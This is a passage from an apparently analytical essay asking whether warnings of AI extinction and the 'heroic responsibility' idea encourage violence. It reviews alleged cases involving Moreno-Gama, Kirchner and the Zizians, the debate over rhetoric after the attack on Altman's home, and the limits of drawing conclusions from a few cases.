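Kirchner's case fits the charge better than Moreno-Gama's in one way. If the reports are accurate, he raised the idea of violence with the people who knew him best and shared his aim, they refused, and he wouldn't accept their answer. A person who followed the principle of conformity would have stopped there. Someone who read Harry's speech as permission to do whatever the job takes might have treated his colleagues' refusal as one more excuse. But this is guesswork, because Kirchner hasn't given his own account and Goldman reports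 nothing he said about heroism or responsibility.

Reichstadter seems to have spent years breaking the law for causes without hurting anyone, which is a reason to doubt that this story is one of escalation from PauseAI's lawful protests to Stop AI's lawbreaking to a threat of murder. He had been arrested for protests before, and in 2022 he climbed a Washington bridge to protest against the Supreme Court's decision on abortion. In December 2025 he went to jail for allegedly defying a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI.

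### The Zizians

The group that journalists call the Zizians was much closer to the rationalist community, and authorities connect it with far more violence. Its alleged leader is Jack LaSota, who blogged under the name Ziz and uses she/her pronouns. She moved in rationalist circles in the San Francisco Bay Area before she turned against the community's main organisations. In 2019 police arrested her and three others after they protested in robes and masks at a retreat for alumni of the Center for Applied Rationality, the nonprofit whose workshop Dixon-Luinenburg had attended.

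Investigators link people in the group to six deaths in Vermont, Pennsylvania and California. HuffPost Greece's *Συνελήφθη η ηγέτης της αίρεσης Zizians* reports that one of the six, US Border Patrol agent David Maland, died on 20 January 2025 in an exchange of gunfire during a traffic stop in Vermont. Press accounts from that year identify the others as a Californian landlord, one member's parents, and two members of the group. In 2025 prosecutors charged two people they associate with the group with murdering Maland and the landlord.

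Nobody has charged LaSota over any of the deaths. Police arrested her and two companions in Maryland in February 2025, after a landowner found the three living in trucks on his property. She has pleaded not guilty to federal charges of illegally possessing guns and ammunition, which carry up to 15 years in prison. At a hearing on 12 November 2026, she asked to drop her court-appointed lawyer and defend herself, and the judge told her he thought this would be a big mistake (Moise, 2026, *Jack „Ziz” LaSota susține că este abuzat în închisoare*).

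HuffPost Greece reports that the group's writings covered radical veganism, gender identity and AI. On her blog, LaSota argued that the two halves of a person's brain can have different values and often want to destroy each other. She was also very hostile to groups that try to improve human thinking, including some that worry about AI. The themes HuffPost Greece describes don't include heroic responsibility.

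This is the deadliest of the three cases, but it is a poor test of the charge that people will kill to prevent extinction. None of the six deaths looks like the result of an attempt to do that. A wish to stop an AI laboratory would not explain the shooting of a border agent at a traffic stop or the killing of a landlord.

The Zizians may be more useful as a warning about deference. LaSota and her friends had broken with the wider community, so its disapproval could do little to restrain them. If the authorities are right that she led the group, its members may have been listening very carefully to one another. The advice to consult others before a drastic act assumes that they will be calmer than you are, or at least wrong in different ways, and that may not hold in a small group that has rejected everyone else.

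### The argument over rhetoric

Within days of the attack on Altman's home, some Silicon Valley figures accused critics of AI of inspiring political violence, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026). Altman connected the attack with a critical magazine profile that he had called "incendiary", a word he later regretted using. He wrote that he had underestimated the power of words and narratives, and he asked the industry to tone down its rhetoric, though he also thought people's fear of AI was valid.

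Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes a newsletter called *AI Panic*, made the fullest version of this charge. She told Goldman that when people like Yudkowsky keep insisting that extinction is imminent, nobody should be surprised if a young, anxious follower looking for a purpose does something extreme. She accepted that Elmore had never advocated violence, but thought that telling activists how little time was left raised the stakes dangerously. She also argued that the threats against OpenAI in November should have been a warning.

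Mauro Lubrano, a lecturer at the University of Bath who studies anti-technology extremism, objects to grouping people who want to destroy technology by force with people who want to regulate or pause it. He thinks it is wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of campaign groups, and that ignoring their concerns could make matters worse. He cites the Luddites, English textile workers who turned to violence after nobody listened to their complaints about new machinery.

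The organisations all condemned the attack. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, called it "despicable and utterly indefensible" the same day in *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026). Yudkowsky argued in "Only Law Can Prevent Extinction" that such attacks couldn't work. PauseAI also claimed that groups like itself make violence less likely. Without them, it said, people would still be afraid, but alone, with nobody urging restraint or offering them anything peaceful to do.

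That theory is sensible, and Sizemore evidently shares it, but it has about as much evidence as the charge does. Nobody has counted the frightened people who joined a march when they might otherwise have turned to violence. Moreno-Gama had access to PauseAI's server for two years and never took up the lawful campaigning it offered. Ward says Moreno-Gama had been publicly advocating peaceful measures, so he may have tried lawful campaigning in his own way and lost patience with it.

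Weiss-Blatt is probably right that warnings of extinction helped determine what Moreno-Gama feared. He says so fairly directly in his alleged writings. It doesn't follow that people should stop giving such warnings. A doctor who tells a patient he has cancer may cause a panic attack, but she should still tell him if it's true. If AI might kill everyone, the public needs to know. Campaigners are also far from the only people giving this warning. Altman himself signed the 2023 statement on extinction.

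It is fairer to criticize how the warning is given. Someone who says the danger is extreme can also say that violence is wrong and suggest what a listener could do about the danger this week. Harry does neither in his speech to Hermione. He tells her that everything is her fault and puts no limit on what she may do about it. An adult reading the speech calmly can supply the limits himself, but a person in a mental health crisis may not, and nobody who repeats the speech to a large audience can know that none of the listeners is in that state. A speaker can easily add a fixed rule against violence, even if it wouldn't have stopped Moreno-Gama, who heard such a rule twice.

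### What a handful of cases can show

This question is hard to answer because nobody has a comparison group, and plenty of people attack companies for reasons unrelated to extinction. The Los Angeles Times article *He calls himself California's Luigi Mangione* (2026) describes Chamel Abdulkarim, a 30-year-old whom prosecutors accuse of burning down a huge paper-goods warehouse in California because his employer didn't pay him enough. He has pleaded not guilty. He too compared himself to Mangione, in several calls and texts, and some people online sympathised with him.

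Fear of AI may have shaped whom Moreno-Gama targeted more than it motivated him. Without it, he might have found a different executive to hate, or he might have kept working at his pizzeria and taking classes at community college. We can't tell which from one case.

Adding Kirchner's alleged threats gives two cases that concern AI, still far too few to show whether warnings of extinction make violence more likely. Suppose that, without the warnings, we would expect one serious attack or threat over this period from people who worry about AI (again, the figure is invented). If such events occur independently, the chance of seeing exactly two is 18%. If the warnings tripled the expected number to three, the chance would be 22%, too close to 18% for two cases to distinguish between these possibilities.

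Illness and isolation are rival explanations for the violence, but they don't rule out a role for rhetoric. Moreno-Gama's lawyer and parents both describe a recent decline in his mental health, and PauseAI's account suggests that he had little contact with other campaigners. Neither account is neutral, since the lawyer has an obvious reason to emphasise illness and PauseAI has one to emphasise distance. A diagnosis also wouldn't clear the rhetoric of blame, because Weiss-Blatt's claim is that such talk endangers vulnerable people in particular.

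The evidence on heroic responsibility itself is even weaker. None of the reporting on these three cases shows anyone citing Harry's speech or using its language. Moreno-Gama's essay argues along similar lines, but so does nearly every call to arms, and a person who has never read any fan fiction can still conclude that he must act because nobody else will. The evidence better supports the complaint that all three cases lacked an effective check from other people. Moreno-Gama had moderators but apparently no confidant, Kirchner allegedly fought with the colleagues who told him no, and LaSota had cut herself off from the people most likely to object.

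Attacks are too rare to measure a speech's effect on them directly, but researchers could study attitudes. They could give volunteers a warning about extinction, add Harry's argument for some and a rule against violence for others, and then ask everyone what they would be willing to do or excuse. Most people who excuse violence in a questionnaire never commit any, so the results would do little to predict who will attack. They would at least show whether "no excuses" makes ordinary readers more tolerant of violence, and whether the added rule cancels that effect.
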